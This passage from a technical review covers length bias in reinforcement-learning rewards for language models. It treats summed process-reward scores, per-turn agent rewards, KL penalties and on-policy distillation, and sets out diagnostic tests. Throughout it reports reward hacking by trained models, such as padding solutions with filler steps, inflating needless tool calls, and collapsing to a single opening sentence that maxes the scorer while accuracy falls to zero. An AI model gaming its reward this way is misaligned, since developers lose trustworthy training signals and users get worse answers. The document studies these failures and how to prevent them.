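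Cheng and colleagues also point out that repeating high-scoring patterns can help a model. If it learns to check results or go back to earlier steps more often, its reasoning may improve.

### Longer steps with higher scores

So far, length has mainly meant the number of steps, but Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, tested whether a PRM also gives higher scores to steps with more words. They took existing solutions to mathematical problems and lengthened each step without changing the number of steps. In one version, they repeated the text of the step. In the other, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite it at greater length while keeping its meaning, including any mistakes. In a manual check of 300 rewritten passages, 95.3 per cent had kept the original meaning.

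The PRM tended to score the longer versions higher. The content and the number of steps stayed almost the same, so summing the scores cannot explain this result, and the bias is in the individual scores.

A sum then multiplies it. Suppose that a step's score is its quality $q_k$ plus a small bonus $b$ for each of its $\ell_k$ tokens. The total for $K$ steps is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(q_k + b\,\ell_k) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k + bT,$$

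where $T$ is the number of tokens in the whole output. The sum thus contains a direct payment per token in addition to whatever the model gains from writing more steps. With a quality of 0.8 per step and a bonus of 0.0005 per token, ten steps of 50 tokens earn 8.25. Doubling the length of every step raises this to 8.5. If the solution instead received only the score of its lowest step, the same padding would raise its reward by 0.025, a tenth as much.

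In this example, splitting the text raises the reward far more than padding it does. The same 500 tokens divided into 20 steps of equal quality score 16.25. This fits the output from Gao and colleagues, in which the steps shrank to single words as their number grew. A preference for long steps would have made them longer. The bias found by Zheng and colleagues may therefore explain some wordiness within steps, but it does not explain that training run well.

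Their correction has two parts. The simpler one is a penalty proportional to the number of tokens in the step. The other is a *bias estimator*, a small language model that learns to predict the part of the score due to length and wordy style. To keep it from judging the reasoning, they add random noise to the numbers that represent its input tokens, which scrambles the content but leaves the token count unchanged. The corrected score is

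$$r^{*} = (r - c)\,\sigma(b_\phi) - \alpha\ell,$$

where $r$ is the PRM's score, $\sigma(b_\phi)$ is the estimator's output converted to a number between 0 and 1, $\ell$ is the length of the step, and $c$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the correction. In the full version, they train the PRM and the estimator together. One part of the training objective weakens the correlation between the PRM's scores and length, and another strengthens the correlation between the estimator's output and length.

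The formula doesn't guarantee that the estimator lowers the scores of long steps. If $r$ is greater than $c$, a larger estimator output raises the corrected score. The objective also uses the square of the estimator's correlation with length, so it treats negative and positive correlations of the same size equally. Only the last term is certain to reduce a score as length grows.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method mainly by using the PRM to choose one of 16 solutions to each problem. The results below are for 500 MATH problems, with solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

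| Scoring method | Accuracy (%) | Average length of chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 44.8 | 555.7 |
| Length penalty only | 44.8 | 495.1 |
| Estimator and penalty, trained separately from the PRM | 48.0 | 370.4 |
| Joint training, without the penalty | 48.2 | 494.9 |
| Full method | 49.2 | 313.2 |

The penalty alone shortened the chosen solutions without making them more accurate, while the full method made them both shorter and more accurate. Removing the penalty from the full method restored most of the lost length and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. On GSM-Plus, a set of school-level problems, the full method raised accuracy from 71.0 to 73.8 per cent.

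The gains were smaller with solutions from weaker models. For MetaMath-Mistral-7B, accuracy on the MATH problems rose only from 37.0 to 37.2 per cent. With another PRM, the version without joint training reduced accuracy on that model's solutions from 43.2 to 42.0 per cent. The design of the test also explains part of the reduction in length, because eight of the 16 candidates were lengthened copies of the other eight. Scoring each original above its copy could shorten the chosen solutions considerably.

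These tests judged each solution by its lowest step score, so they provide little evidence about training on summed step scores. But Zheng and colleagues also ran one GRPO experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The corrected PRM led to higher accuracy and shorter outputs than the unchanged one, as we would expect if the bias in the scores also affects training.

### The sum and the scorer as causes

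Cheng and colleagues identify summing step scores as the main cause of the problems with PRMs. Gao and colleagues describe both a scorer that fails to recognise useless repetition and a total reward with no upper limit. These explanations are compatible because the gain from padding is the number of extra steps multiplied by their average score. A developer can prevent padding from increasing the reward by limiting the total or by ensuring that useless steps score zero or less on average.

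Relying on the scorer to prevent padding requires it to be extremely accurate. Cheng and colleagues used a generation limit of 8,192 tokens, which leaves room for more than 500 steps of 16 tokens. If a correct answer earns 5, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, 500 useless steps earn less in total than the answer only if they average below 0.01. The filler in the printed output scored over ten times that, even though the PRM had rated it far below the opening steps.

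A model could pad its solutions indefinitely even if the judge of correctness were perfect, because each true but useless statement would earn the full score.

The most direct evidence against summing step scores comes from Cheng and colleagues, who kept the same PRM but replaced the sum with a version of the lowest step score. Training on the PRM alone then remained stable until step 270 instead of collapsing at step 25, so the sum accounts for the early collapse. Training still failed eventually, when the model learned to produce short, irrelevant outputs that the PRM scored highly.

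### Agents with a reward for each turn

The same arithmetic applies to agents that work over many turns. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 0.1 for every valid tool call and 1 for finishing the task. Eleven needless calls then earn more than finishing the task, and a long run has room for many more. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, among the weaknesses of earlier methods that use hand-written rewards for running tools.

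Their own method, iStar, rewards every turn, yet episodes became shorter as success rose. They tested it on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a suitable item, and VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes boxes onto targets. A turn consists of the agent's reasoning and the action that follows. Its reward comes from a second language model, which learns from pairs of better and worse episodes, and equals

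$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the text of the turn, $o_{1:t}$ is what the agent has observed so far and $x$ is the task. The reward is positive if the second model $\pi_\phi$ gives the turn a higher probability than the agent's previous version $\pi_{\text{old}}$ did, and negative if it gives a lower one.

The training algorithm does not add up these rewards over the episode. It normalises them across all turns in a group of episodes for the same task, then gives each turn the advantage

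$$A(a_t) = A^{\text{episode}} + \alpha A^{\text{turn}}(a_t).$$

The first term depends on the result of the whole episode, and the second depends only on the turn's own reward. The rewards of later turns don't count toward a turn, so the agent gets no credit for prolonging the episode. An unnecessary turn with a high reward can still become more probable, but its reward doesn't reinforce the turns before it, as it would if rewards were summed.

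With this method, agents built on models of about 7 billion parameters succeeded in 86.5 per cent of WebShop tasks and 91.7 per cent of VisualSokoban puzzles, averaged over three training runs. The same algorithm with only outcome rewards reached 77.4 and 86.3 per cent. Episodes can therefore be shorter even with per-turn rewards, at least when the rewards can be negative and the algorithm doesn't accumulate them.

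Liu and colleagues also tried a version closer to a sum, in which they added the turn rewards to the outcome reward before computing the advantage. This did not visibly lower the success rate. The success rates below come from a single training run for each method.

| Rewards | WebShop (%) | VisualSokoban (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Turn rewards added to the outcome reward | 81.3 | 88.3 |
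| Separate advantages (iStar) | 89.1 | 93.0 |

With one run per method, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The turn rewards could be negative as well as positive, so this test does not show that adding up positive rewards is safe.

Another variant used VisualSokoban's own step penalties and reached 87.5 per cent. This result offers little evidence about summed penalties, because Liu and colleagues used the step penalties only in the separate advantage for each turn. Normalisation removes any penalty that is the same for every turn, which also removes the incentive to finish sooner.

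## Per-token log-ratio rewards: stopping early and running on

The KL penalty and on-policy distillation both give every token a *log-ratio reward*, similar to the turn reward in iStar:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{other}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{other}}$ is the reference model for the KL penalty and the teacher for distillation. In distillation, $\beta$ is normally 1.

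This reward is zero or negative on average, so summing it over tokens should favour short outputs. Yet students in distillation often keep writing until they reach the generation limit. Developers usually don't sum the rewards there, which removes that pressure, and the reward for a single token can still discourage the student from stopping.

### The cost of each token under a KL penalty

A single token can get a positive KL reward. Suppose the model in training gives "so" a probability of 80 per cent and "but" 20 per cent, while the reference model gives them 60 and 40 per cent. Before the reward is multiplied by $\beta$, it is $\log(0.6/0.8) = -0.29$ for "so" and $\log(0.4/0.2) = +0.69$ for "but". The average is still negative, at −0.09, because the model writes "so" four times as often.

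The average can't be positive for any pair of models. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid s)}\right] \le \log \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid s)} = \log 1 = 0 .$$

The left-hand side is the negative KL divergence at that position, which is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. The expected reward for each further token is therefore negative or, at best, zero.

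Suppose the divergence is 0.05 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms) and $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty is 0.5 for a 100-token output and 2 for a 400-token output. If a correct answer receives a reward of 1, its net reward is 0.5 at 100 tokens and −1 at 400. At 10,000 tokens, the divergence would have to stay below 0.001 nats per token for a correct answer to have a positive net reward.

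The penalty can also be too weak to matter. Gao and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in the runs where the model padded its solutions with one-word steps. At a log-ratio of 0.05 nats per token, the penalty for a three-token step is 0.015, while the PRM reward for such steps was between 0.12 and 0.20.

The penalty per token varies, however. Halfway through a formula, both models may give the next symbol a probability near 1, so it adds almost nothing to the penalty. Ending early can also be penalized. If the model ends its output with a probability of 90 per cent where the reference model would do so with 1 per cent, the end token alone adds $0.1 \times \log 90 = 0.45$ to the penalty, as much as 90 tokens at 0.05 nats each. The KL penalty therefore also discourages a sudden shift to shorter outputs.

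A model that maximised the objective exactly would feel no length pressure from the penalty at all. For a reward $R$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives the total penalty for an output:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = R(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x).$$

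Length does not appear on the right-hand side, so two outputs with the same reward get the same total penalty even if one is ten times as long. Real training doesn't reach this optimum. All tokens share the same network weights, so an update that changes, say, the model's style can raise the divergence at nearly every position. The penalty then grows with length, and the model can reduce it by moving back towards the reference model or by writing less.

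The effect on length also depends on where the developer puts the KL term. If it is part of the reward, each token's reward-to-go includes the KL penalties on all later tokens. If it is a separate term in the training loss, it usually only pulls the next-token probabilities towards the reference at the positions the model has reached, so the end token gets no credit for avoiding later penalties. The figures above are calculations, and a direct measurement would compare two training runs that differ only in this placement.

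### From the full sum to the immediate reward

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own outputs, aims to minimise the KL divergence between the two models over whole outputs. In *Trust Region Policy Distillation*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the corresponding update as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \sum_{k=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_T(y_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid s_k)}\right],$$

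where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The inner sum is the reward-to-go. It has the same form as a KL penalty with the teacher as the reference model, but there is no reward for correctness to offset it.

If the student differs from the teacher by 0.2 nats per token, the expected reward-to-go is about −10 for a token followed by 50 others and about −100 for one followed by 500. Only the end token has no later penalties. The expected sum is highest when the student is identical to the teacher and so writes outputs of the same lengths, but early in training the easiest way to raise it may be to end outputs sooner.

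The sum is also noisy. If the log-ratios of single tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the sum over 2,500 tokens has a standard deviation of 50, which hides the effect of any one token. Xie and colleagues name length bias and high variance as the problems with the cumulative reward, and report that developers commonly use only the immediate reward instead:

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

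This is the same as setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. The number of tokens still to come no longer affects the credit for the current one, so the sum no longer favors shorter or longer outputs. But a token can now score well even if it leads to text to which the teacher would assign very low probability.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, derive how the change affects stopping. ("EOS" stands for "end of sequence", another name for the end token.) Let $p(s)$ be the student's probability of stopping after the text $s$, and let $C(s)$ be the divergence from the teacher that the student can expect to accumulate after its next token. Stopping contributes nothing to $C(s)$ because no text follows it. Compared with the immediate reward, the full reward-to-go adds

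$$p(s)\,C(s) \ge 0$$

to the expected update of the end token's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. Suppose $p(s) = 0.2$ and continuing would lead to another 250 tokens at 0.2 nats each. Continuing then costs 50 nats, $C(s)$ is $0.8 \times 50 = 40$, and the immediate reward omits an upward push of 8.

The immediate reward can still make stopping more probable where the teacher is more likely to stop than the student, but it does so less than the full sum would. The difference shrinks as the student becomes more like the teacher. It is also small when $p(s)$ is close to zero, so restoring the full sum would do little for a student that already gives its end token almost no probability.

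In their own method, Xie and colleagues compromise by adding the immediate reward to the average of all later rewards, much as length-normalised preference training averages over tokens. If every reward is −0.2, each earlier token gets −0.4 and the end token gets −0.2, because nothing follows it. The end token keeps a small advantage that doesn't grow with output length.

They report that this return discourages both very short and very long outputs. With an 8-billion-parameter student, their method reached 50.4 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, compared with 24.6 per cent for standard distillation. The gain can't be attributed to the averaging alone, because the method also limits how negative a single reward can be and reuses each batch for several updates.

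### Rewards for repetition

Removing the sum does not keep outputs at a stable length. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) used the immediate reward to train two students, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematical problems, testing three combinations of student and teacher. They tracked the share of outputs that reached the generation limit (the clipping ratio). To detect heavy repetition, they also tracked the share of long outputs whose last 10,000 characters a standard compression program could shrink more than tenfold, since only very repetitive text compresses that well.

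At first, the clipping ratio stayed at about 0.5 for the smaller student and 0.23 for the larger one, almost no outputs were heavily repetitive, and accuracy rose. Then, within about 30 training steps, the clipping ratio jumped towards 1, the share of heavily repetitive outputs rose from near zero to between 0.3 and 0.6, and accuracy on test problems dropped. This happened in all three combinations, although the teacher and the reward formula had not changed.

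This happens because the student and teacher both become nearly certain of the next word after a sentence has appeared several times in a row. If the student gives that word a probability of 90 per cent and the teacher gives it 99 per cent, the reward is +0.10. The models disagree more in ordinary reasoning. If the student gives a token 50 per cent and the teacher gives it 40 per cent, the reward is −0.22. Luo and colleagues found that both models' probabilities rose sharply when outputs lengthened, and that the teacher's rose more.

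They put the average reward for repetitive tokens at roughly four to nine times that for other tokens. This multiple is hard to interpret because the average log-ratio over everything the student samples can't be positive, and four times a negative reward would be worse. Which tokens get higher rewards matters more than the multiple. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, explain that when most rewards are negative, training mainly lowers probabilities by different amounts. Tokens with rewards near zero lose the least, so they can become more likely relative to other tokens without a large reward.

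Repetition also reinforces itself, because the student trains on its own outputs. Repetitive tokens were rare at first and had little effect on the updates. As they became more common, they affected the updates more, which made later outputs more repetitive. After the collapse, they made up about 30 per cent of all tokens.

Luo and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing complete, correct solutions from another model into every batch and adding a loss term that keeps the student close to its initial version. The clipping ratio then stayed flat throughout training with one teacher and rose slightly near the end with another.

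Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 28.9 to 36.1 per cent for the smaller student and from 43.8 to 47.6 per cent for the larger one. Part of this gain may come from the extra solutions themselves. In a separate test with the smaller student, the KL term alone raised accuracy from 28.0 to 29.7 per cent, and adding the solutions raised it to 35.7 per cent.

### When student and teacher use different end tokens

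Yang and colleagues found a simpler cause in September 2026. Many models have more than one end token. A *base model*, which has learned only to continue text, typically stops with the token that marks the end of a document, while a chat model made from it typically stops with the one that marks the end of its turn in a conversation. When the chat model is distilled into a base model, the teacher and student therefore use different tokens to stop.

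Their main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and Qwen3-4B as the teacher. Suppose the student is about to stop and gives its own end token a probability of 0.8. The teacher would also stop, but gives 0.9 to its own end token and only 0.001 to the student's. The immediate reward is

$$\log \frac{0.001}{0.8} \approx -6.7 .$$

The update lowers the probability of the student's end token even though the two models agree that the output should end.

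The student can't easily learn the teacher's end token instead, because the teacher scores only tokens that the student writes. Near the end of an output, the student gave that token a probability of about $10^{-11}$. Training covered 12,800 outputs of at most 7,168 tokens each. If the probability were the same at every position, the student would write the token fewer than 0.001 times on average in the whole run.

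The probability of the student's own end token fell from about 0.8 early in training to near zero, and many outputs ran to the length limit. These outputs often gave the correct answer early, then repeated it or looped. Some graders mark such outputs wrong. Yang and colleagues used one that searches for the answer only in the last 300 characters, so a measured loss of accuracy can come from the failure to stop rather than from worse reasoning.

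They compared four fixes:

| Fix | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared stop set | Generation stops at either end token | Almost no change |
| Teacher-side mapping | The teacher's probability for all end tokens counts towards the student's token | Length much closer to the teacher's |
| Single stop action | Each model's end-token probabilities are summed and treated as one action | Length much closer to the teacher's |
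| Single end token | Teacher-side mapping, and the student can write only its own end token | Length much closer to the teacher's |

The first fix changes how the software runs the student but not the reward. The student still gets a reward of −6.7 for writing its own end token, and it almost never writes the other end token. The remaining three fixes change the reward, and under all three the student's stopping probability no longer collapsed. With the single stop action, the teacher's total probability of stopping in the example is 0.901, so the reward becomes $\log(0.901/0.8) \approx +0.12$.

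Yang and colleagues argue that computing the divergence over all possible tokens, not just the one the student wrote, would do little to solve the problem. The student's own probabilities also weight that update, so a token with probability $10^{-11}$ would barely change in probability. They did not test this because it would take too much compute.

The mismatch also appeared in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, two other families of open models. In Gemma 3, the student and teacher have the same official list of end tokens but put their probability on different ones, so a developer has to measure the probabilities to find the mismatch, because comparing the models' settings would not reveal it. The single stop action shortened outputs in all three families, although the Llama student still wrote considerably more than its teacher. It changed accuracy only modestly, and the Llama student scored close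 to zero with or without it.

### Inflation that remains after the fix

Even with matching stop actions, outputs in all three families grew longer before they became shorter again. Yang and colleagues suggest that the missing term $p(s)\,C(s)$ contributes to this early growth, since it is largest while the student still differs greatly from the teacher. The timing fits, but they did not train with the full reward-to-go to see whether the growth disappears, which would settle the question.

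A second kind of growth has not yet been explained. K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model, has public checkpoints from several stages of training. Yang and colleagues used the final model as the teacher and earlier versions as students. Students from the two later stages already gave substantial probability to the teacher's end token. Their outputs did not grow uncontrollably in length, and the single stop action made little difference to them.

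The earliest student preferred a different end token from the teacher, but it wrote the teacher's token often enough to receive feedback on it, and ordinary distillation taught it to switch. Late in the 400-step run, however, the probabilities of both end tokens fell towards zero, and almost every output reached the length limit. The same thing happened more gradually with the single stop action, so a mismatch between tokens can't be the cause. The pattern resembles the collapse that Luo and colleagues observed, but nobody has shown that the two share a mechanism.

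### How cut-off outputs distort training

An output that reaches the generation limit contains no end token, so with immediate rewards the teacher gives it no direct feedback on stopping. When nearly all outputs are cut off this way, even a teacher that strongly favours stopping has almost no end tokens to reinforce. A cut-off output also avoids the large penalty on a mismatched end token, and distillation alone has no outcome reward that would count the missing ending as a failure.

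Cut-off outputs also make up a large share of each update. Yang and colleagues averaged the loss over all tokens in a batch. If one output in ten reaches 7,168 tokens and the rest average 800, it supplies about half of the tokens. Most of those may come from a repetitive ending, where the teacher is scoring text unlike anything it would generate.

Cui and colleagues measured how large this effect can get, using the same student and teacher as in the main end-token experiment but different training problems and a limit of 8,192 tokens. The results are for competition problems from AIME 2024 to 2026.

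| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) | Clipping ratio (%) | Severe repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6 | 3,090 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Student before training | 0.2 | 1,180 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Student after training | 5.4 | 8,160 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

The teacher rarely wrote long outputs, so the student did not copy them from it. To find their source, Cui and colleagues sorted outputs that the student had written before training into ten groups by the teacher's average reward per token. The groups with the highest rewards contained the longest, most repetitive and most often cut-off outputs, and almost none of the answers in the top group were correct. These outputs were rare at first, but training made them common. The problem was not visible in the training loss, which still fell smoothly.

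They then removed all cut-off outputs from the loss and changed nothing else. The student's outputs again grew longer at first, but it later recovered, although only about 10 per cent of the sampled outputs still contributed to training. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 10.2 to 13.2 per cent. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, it rose from 10.5 to 13.1 per cent. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, it rose by only half a percentage point, and accuracy fell on two of the four benchmarks.

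An end-token mismatch probably contributed to this collapse, since Yang and colleagues found it in the same models. But removing cut-off outputs does not change the reward for the student's end token in the remaining outputs, so if the mismatch was present, the student recovered despite it. This suggests that training on long repetitive text causes much of the collapse.

Starting from a better student also prevented the collapse. Cui and colleagues used a version of the student that had first been trained on written solutions, and it rarely produced outputs that the teacher wrongly scored highly. This version reached 16.4 per cent, but it had started out stronger.

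### A teacher with longer outputs than the student can write

Sometimes the teacher would keep writing where the student would stop. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) distilled SU-01, a model for mathematical proofs that can reason for more than 100,000 tokens, into students limited to 32,000 tokens in training. Such a teacher may give every end token a low probability when the student would finish, so combining the end tokens would not remove the penalty for stopping. With ordinary distillation, the students' outputs became longer and more repetitive, and more of them hit the limit.

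He and colleagues first removed the reward from two special tokens, the one that closes the student's reasoning and the one that ends its answer. This reduced the number of cut-off outputs, but the number rose sharply again late in training. The penalty on these two tokens was therefore not the only cause, and rewards on ordinary tokens can lengthen outputs too. For example, if they make the student more likely to start another check, it reaches fewer places where it would stop.

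A separate run added a KL loss between the student and its initial version, with a weight of 0.5, and the clipping ratio fell to nearly zero. Because this KL term is part of the loss and not a summed reward, it does not reward short outputs, so the result is not evidence that a summed KL penalty changes output length. The term probably works by keeping the student close to a model that could already end its outputs.

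The weight seems to matter. Cui and colleagues used the same kind of term with a weight of 0.001, and their student still collapsed, although their models and data were also different. Too much weight can also keep the student from learning. When He and colleagues distilled SU-01 into GLM-4.7-Flash, the student scored 37.2 per cent on a proof benchmark with a weight of 0.5, 39.7 with 1.0 and 38.0 with 1.2.

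Accuracy was highest with both changes combined. Intern-S2-Preview, a student with about 30 billion parameters, scored 21.7 per cent on the same benchmark before distillation. It reached 38.1 per cent when the special tokens had no reward, 38.5 per cent with the KL loss and 44.5 per cent with both. Some of the additional length was useful, since the same student reached only 38.8 per cent with a training limit of 6,000 tokens instead of 32,000.

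### Distillation that makes outputs shorter

Log-ratio rewards don't always lengthen outputs. Cui and colleagues also used JustRL-1.5B as a teacher, which other researchers had trained from the student model by reinforcement learning. This teacher gave higher average rewards to outputs that were shorter and more often correct. Distillation raised the student's accuracy from 20.9 to 37.1 per cent, while its average length fell from 11,190 to 9,720 tokens, close to the teacher's 9,300. The clipping ratio rose from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent, so the number of unfinished outputs can grow even when the average length falls.

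Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a teacher close to the student to control length in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*. They found that during reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, answers kept growing even on problems the model already solved every time. GRPO gives such problems an advantage of zero, so nothing preserves the short answers while updates from harder problems change the shared weights. Their method keeps the usual reward on unsolved problems and, on solved ones, distils from a teacher that is a running average of the model's own recent weights.

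They measured how much longer outputs on solved problems were than the shortest average length that ordinary reinforcement learning had reached at the required accuracy. This excess fell from 19.0 to −3.7 per cent on single-turn reasoning and from 31.4 to 13.7 per cent on multi-turn tasks. The version with these results compares the two models at each position on the teacher's most probable tokens and the end tokens, not only on the token the student wrote, so the student gets feedback about stopping even where it continues.

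## Testing a reward for length dependence before and during training

Several of the failures described so far became visible only after training had damaged the model. A developer can find many of them earlier because a reward function can score any text, including text edited by hand. The basic method is to change an output's length while holding its quality fixed, then check whether the return changes.

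### Padding a correct solution

Gao and colleagues tested their rewards in this way. In their example, a boy with 220 baseball cards wants to keep at least half and divide the rest equally among five brothers. A language model correctly works out in three steps that he can keep 110. Gao and colleagues then padded the solution by adding empty steps such as "Step done." and "Step end." to the end, by repeating a middle step, or by repeating the last sentence, "The answer is: 110". The padding doesn't change the answer, so the correctness reward cancels when they compare the returns of the padded and original solutions.

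They applied the test to the raw sum of PRM scores and to two common corrections. Length normalisation divides each score by the number of steps, which turns the sum into an average. The length penalty subtracts an amount from each step's score. They call this penalty constant, but their formula subtracts $k \cdot c$ from step $k$, so it grows with each step. Under a constant penalty of 0.1, a filler step that scores 0.15 always adds to the return. Under the growing penalty with $c = 0.01$, the same filler step adds to the return only if it comes before step 15.

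The raw sum and the length penalty gave much higher returns to solutions padded with empty steps or a repeated middle step. When the last sentence was repeated enough times, the length penalty and length normalisation also ranked the padded solution above the original. Gao and colleagues report that their bounded rewards, Clip and Delta, limited the returns from padding.

The corrections fail on different kinds of padding. Suppose, for example, the original steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the developer adds ten more steps.

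| Solution | Sum | Average | Sum with a penalty of 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 3 steps | 2.4 | 0.80 | 2.1 |
| With 10 empty steps at 0.15 | 3.9 | 0.30 | 2.6 |
| With 10 copies of a middle step at 0.75 | 9.9 | 0.76 | 8.6 |
| With 10 copies of the last sentence at 0.95 | 11.9 | 0.92 | 10.6 |

Adding a step raises the summed reward if the step scores above zero, and raises the penalised sum if the step scores above the per-step penalty. Added steps raise the average reward only if they score higher on average than the existing steps. Empty steps usually don't score that high, but a step that simply states the correct answer may.

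Testing a process reward model (PRM) with padded responses takes little compute. The PRM scores each step using only that step and the text before it, so padding at the end doesn't change the earlier scores, and the developer only has to score the new steps. If the padding is inserted in the middle, the developer also has to rescore every later step.

### Scorers that pass and still fail

A padding test covers only the changes the developer thinks of. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o make the steps of existing solutions wordier or terser without changing the mathematics. The scores hardly changed. Wordier steps lowered them by an average of 0.01 for the PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 0.03 for the PRM Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B.

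Zheng and colleagues found that longer steps score higher. Tiwari and colleagues may have reached a different result because they used different PRMs, or because they judged each solution by its lowest or last step score, which hides changes in the other steps. Either way, a developer can't assume a result for one PRM holds for another.

Training on these scorers still failed when Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and no correctness reward. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." With a smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. The wording test did not include that smaller version, so only the Qwen result directly shows that a PRM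 can pass the test and still fail as a training reward. The Qwen run also made outputs too short rather than padded, so a useful set of test cases includes an empty answer, a single opening sentence and a plan with no solution.

The same kind of edit is more informative when the developer applies it to outputs from the model in training. The model's solutions to a separate set of competition problems had an average Skywork score of 0.246 before training and 0.641 after. Rephrasing the later solutions without changing the mathematics lowered their average to 0.472, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 per cent, depended on wording. A developer could test for length dependence in the same way, by condensing the current outputs and measuring how much of the gain disappears.

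### Shifting every score

Another test is to add a constant to every step score and check whether the ranking of sampled outputs changes. Suppose a model writes three answers to one problem, and a correct answer earns 5 on top of its step scores.

| Output | Steps | Return | Return with 0.2 added per step | Return with 0.8 subtracted per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 4 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 5.2 |
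| B, correct | 10 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| C, wrong | 12 | 7.2 | 9.6 | −2.4 |

Adding 0.2 moves the wrong answer C above the correct answer A, and subtracting 0.8 moves A above B. The constant at which A and C tie is the difference in their returns divided by the difference in their steps:

$$c = \frac{G_A - G_C}{K_C - K_A} = \frac{8.4 - 7.2}{12 - 4} = 0.15 .$$

A large enough constant can reorder any two outputs of different lengths, so the useful measurement is the smallest constant that does so. Here, a shift of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 puts a wrong answer ahead of a correct one, so the ranking depends heavily on where the scale's zero happens to be. A developer can calculate the smallest such constant for every pair of correct and wrong answers to the same problem and look for small values.

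The constant should be added to the raw PRM scores, before normalisation or any other processing, because the arbitrary zero enters there. A reward can pass the test and still depend on length. An average of the scores always passes, because the constant raises every output's average equally, but appending copies of the last sentence can still increase the average. The step-score version of GRPO also passes, although its sums still depend on the number of steps.

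### Return against length at equal correctness

The padding test uses artificial text. To see how length affects the return of outputs that the model really writes, a developer can sample many answers to each problem, separate the correct from the wrong ones, and fit a line within each group:

$$G_i = a_q + b\,K_i + \varepsilon_i .$$

Here $G_i$ is the return of output $i$, $K_i$ is its number of steps, $\varepsilon_i$ is the residual, and the slope $b$ is the average change in return per extra step. Each problem $q$ has its own constant $a_q$, because hard problems tend to need more steps and may also get lower scores.

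Suppose the model writes a third correct answer to the problem above, with 6 steps and a return of 10.0. Across the three correct answers, the slope of return against number of steps is about 0.76 per step. Correctness adds 5 to the return, so about 6.5 extra steps raise it as much as being right does.

The slope may partly reflect quality, since a longer correct solution may contain a useful check, and Zheng and colleagues note that extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses mathematical questions for a cleaner test of reward models that score whole answers. It compares very short correct answers with versions that a language model has extended, to an average of 477 words, while keeping them correct. An older reward model based on DeBERTa preferred the longer answers, but some state-of-the-art models overcorrected and penalised them.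 The paper's target is a reward that doesn't depend on length when correctness is the same. This corresponds to a slope of zero within each group, and it means that verbosity alone can't make a wrong answer outscore a correct one.

A second regression, of each step's score on its number of tokens, separates a bias in the scorer from the effect of summing. *LUCID* (2026) reports such a bias in GPT-5-mini, which was not built as a PRM but can rate reasoning steps. The share of steps it rated correct was 7 to 10 percentage points too low for steps of up to 200 characters and about 30 points too low for longer ones. Position also contributes to this gap, because long steps tend to come late in a solution, where the ratings are also too harsh. The regression should therefore include the step's position, and preferably its type, since calculations tend to be the longest steps.

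The two slopes can have opposite signs. If a developer added up ratings like these, each further step would increase the return, even though long steps score poorly. The model could increase its return by splitting long steps into short ones.

### What to log during training

Tests run before training measure the reward only on existing text, and the model produces new text during training. As training runs, a developer can log the number of tokens and steps per output, the tokens per step, the clipping ratio, a repetition score and the probability of the end token.

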